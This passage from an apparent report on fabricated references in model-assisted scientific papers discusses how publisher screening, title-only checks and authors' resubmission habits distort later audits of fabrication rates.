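PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires some intent, which the author's institution judges. A low number of misconduct findings would therefore be a poor measure of how many fabrications publishers have handled.

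### What screening does to later audits

Screening lowers $s$, so it will lower published rates even if researchers use models just as much and the models don't improve. If a screen removed 80% of fabrications from papers bound for arXiv, the rate would fall from 0.39% to about 0.08%. Someone who looked only at published papers could mistake the drop for better models or more careful authors.

Models may be improving too. TechInsider, a Russian science magazine, reports a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never cited nonexistent works. If $f$ falls while conferences introduce screening, we can't tell from published papers alone how much each lowered the published rate. Higher use of models would raise that rate.

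The kind of check also determines which fabrications remain. A screen that compared only titles would accept a real title with the wrong authors, such as the computing education example from Denny and colleagues' audit. An audit that also compared only titles would miss the same references and could suggest that fabrication had almost disappeared, so later audits will need to compare authors too.

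Authors can run the same checkers before they submit. Some will find that a paper doesn't exist and remove the claim that relied on it. Others may replace the reference with the nearest real one, as repair software can, and later audits will count the replacement as genuine.

Authors may also send rejected papers unchanged to venues that don't screen. If they do, the rate will fall at the leading conferences and rise at the other venues, and an audit limited to leading conferences won't measure the rise. One way to avoid this problem is to study rejected manuscripts, as Zhao and colleagues did with those rejected by arXiv. Conferences that screen could similarly report how many references they checked, flagged and confirmed as fabricated at submission. Researchers could then track the rate before and after screening, and estimate $s$ for each field instead of assuming it.
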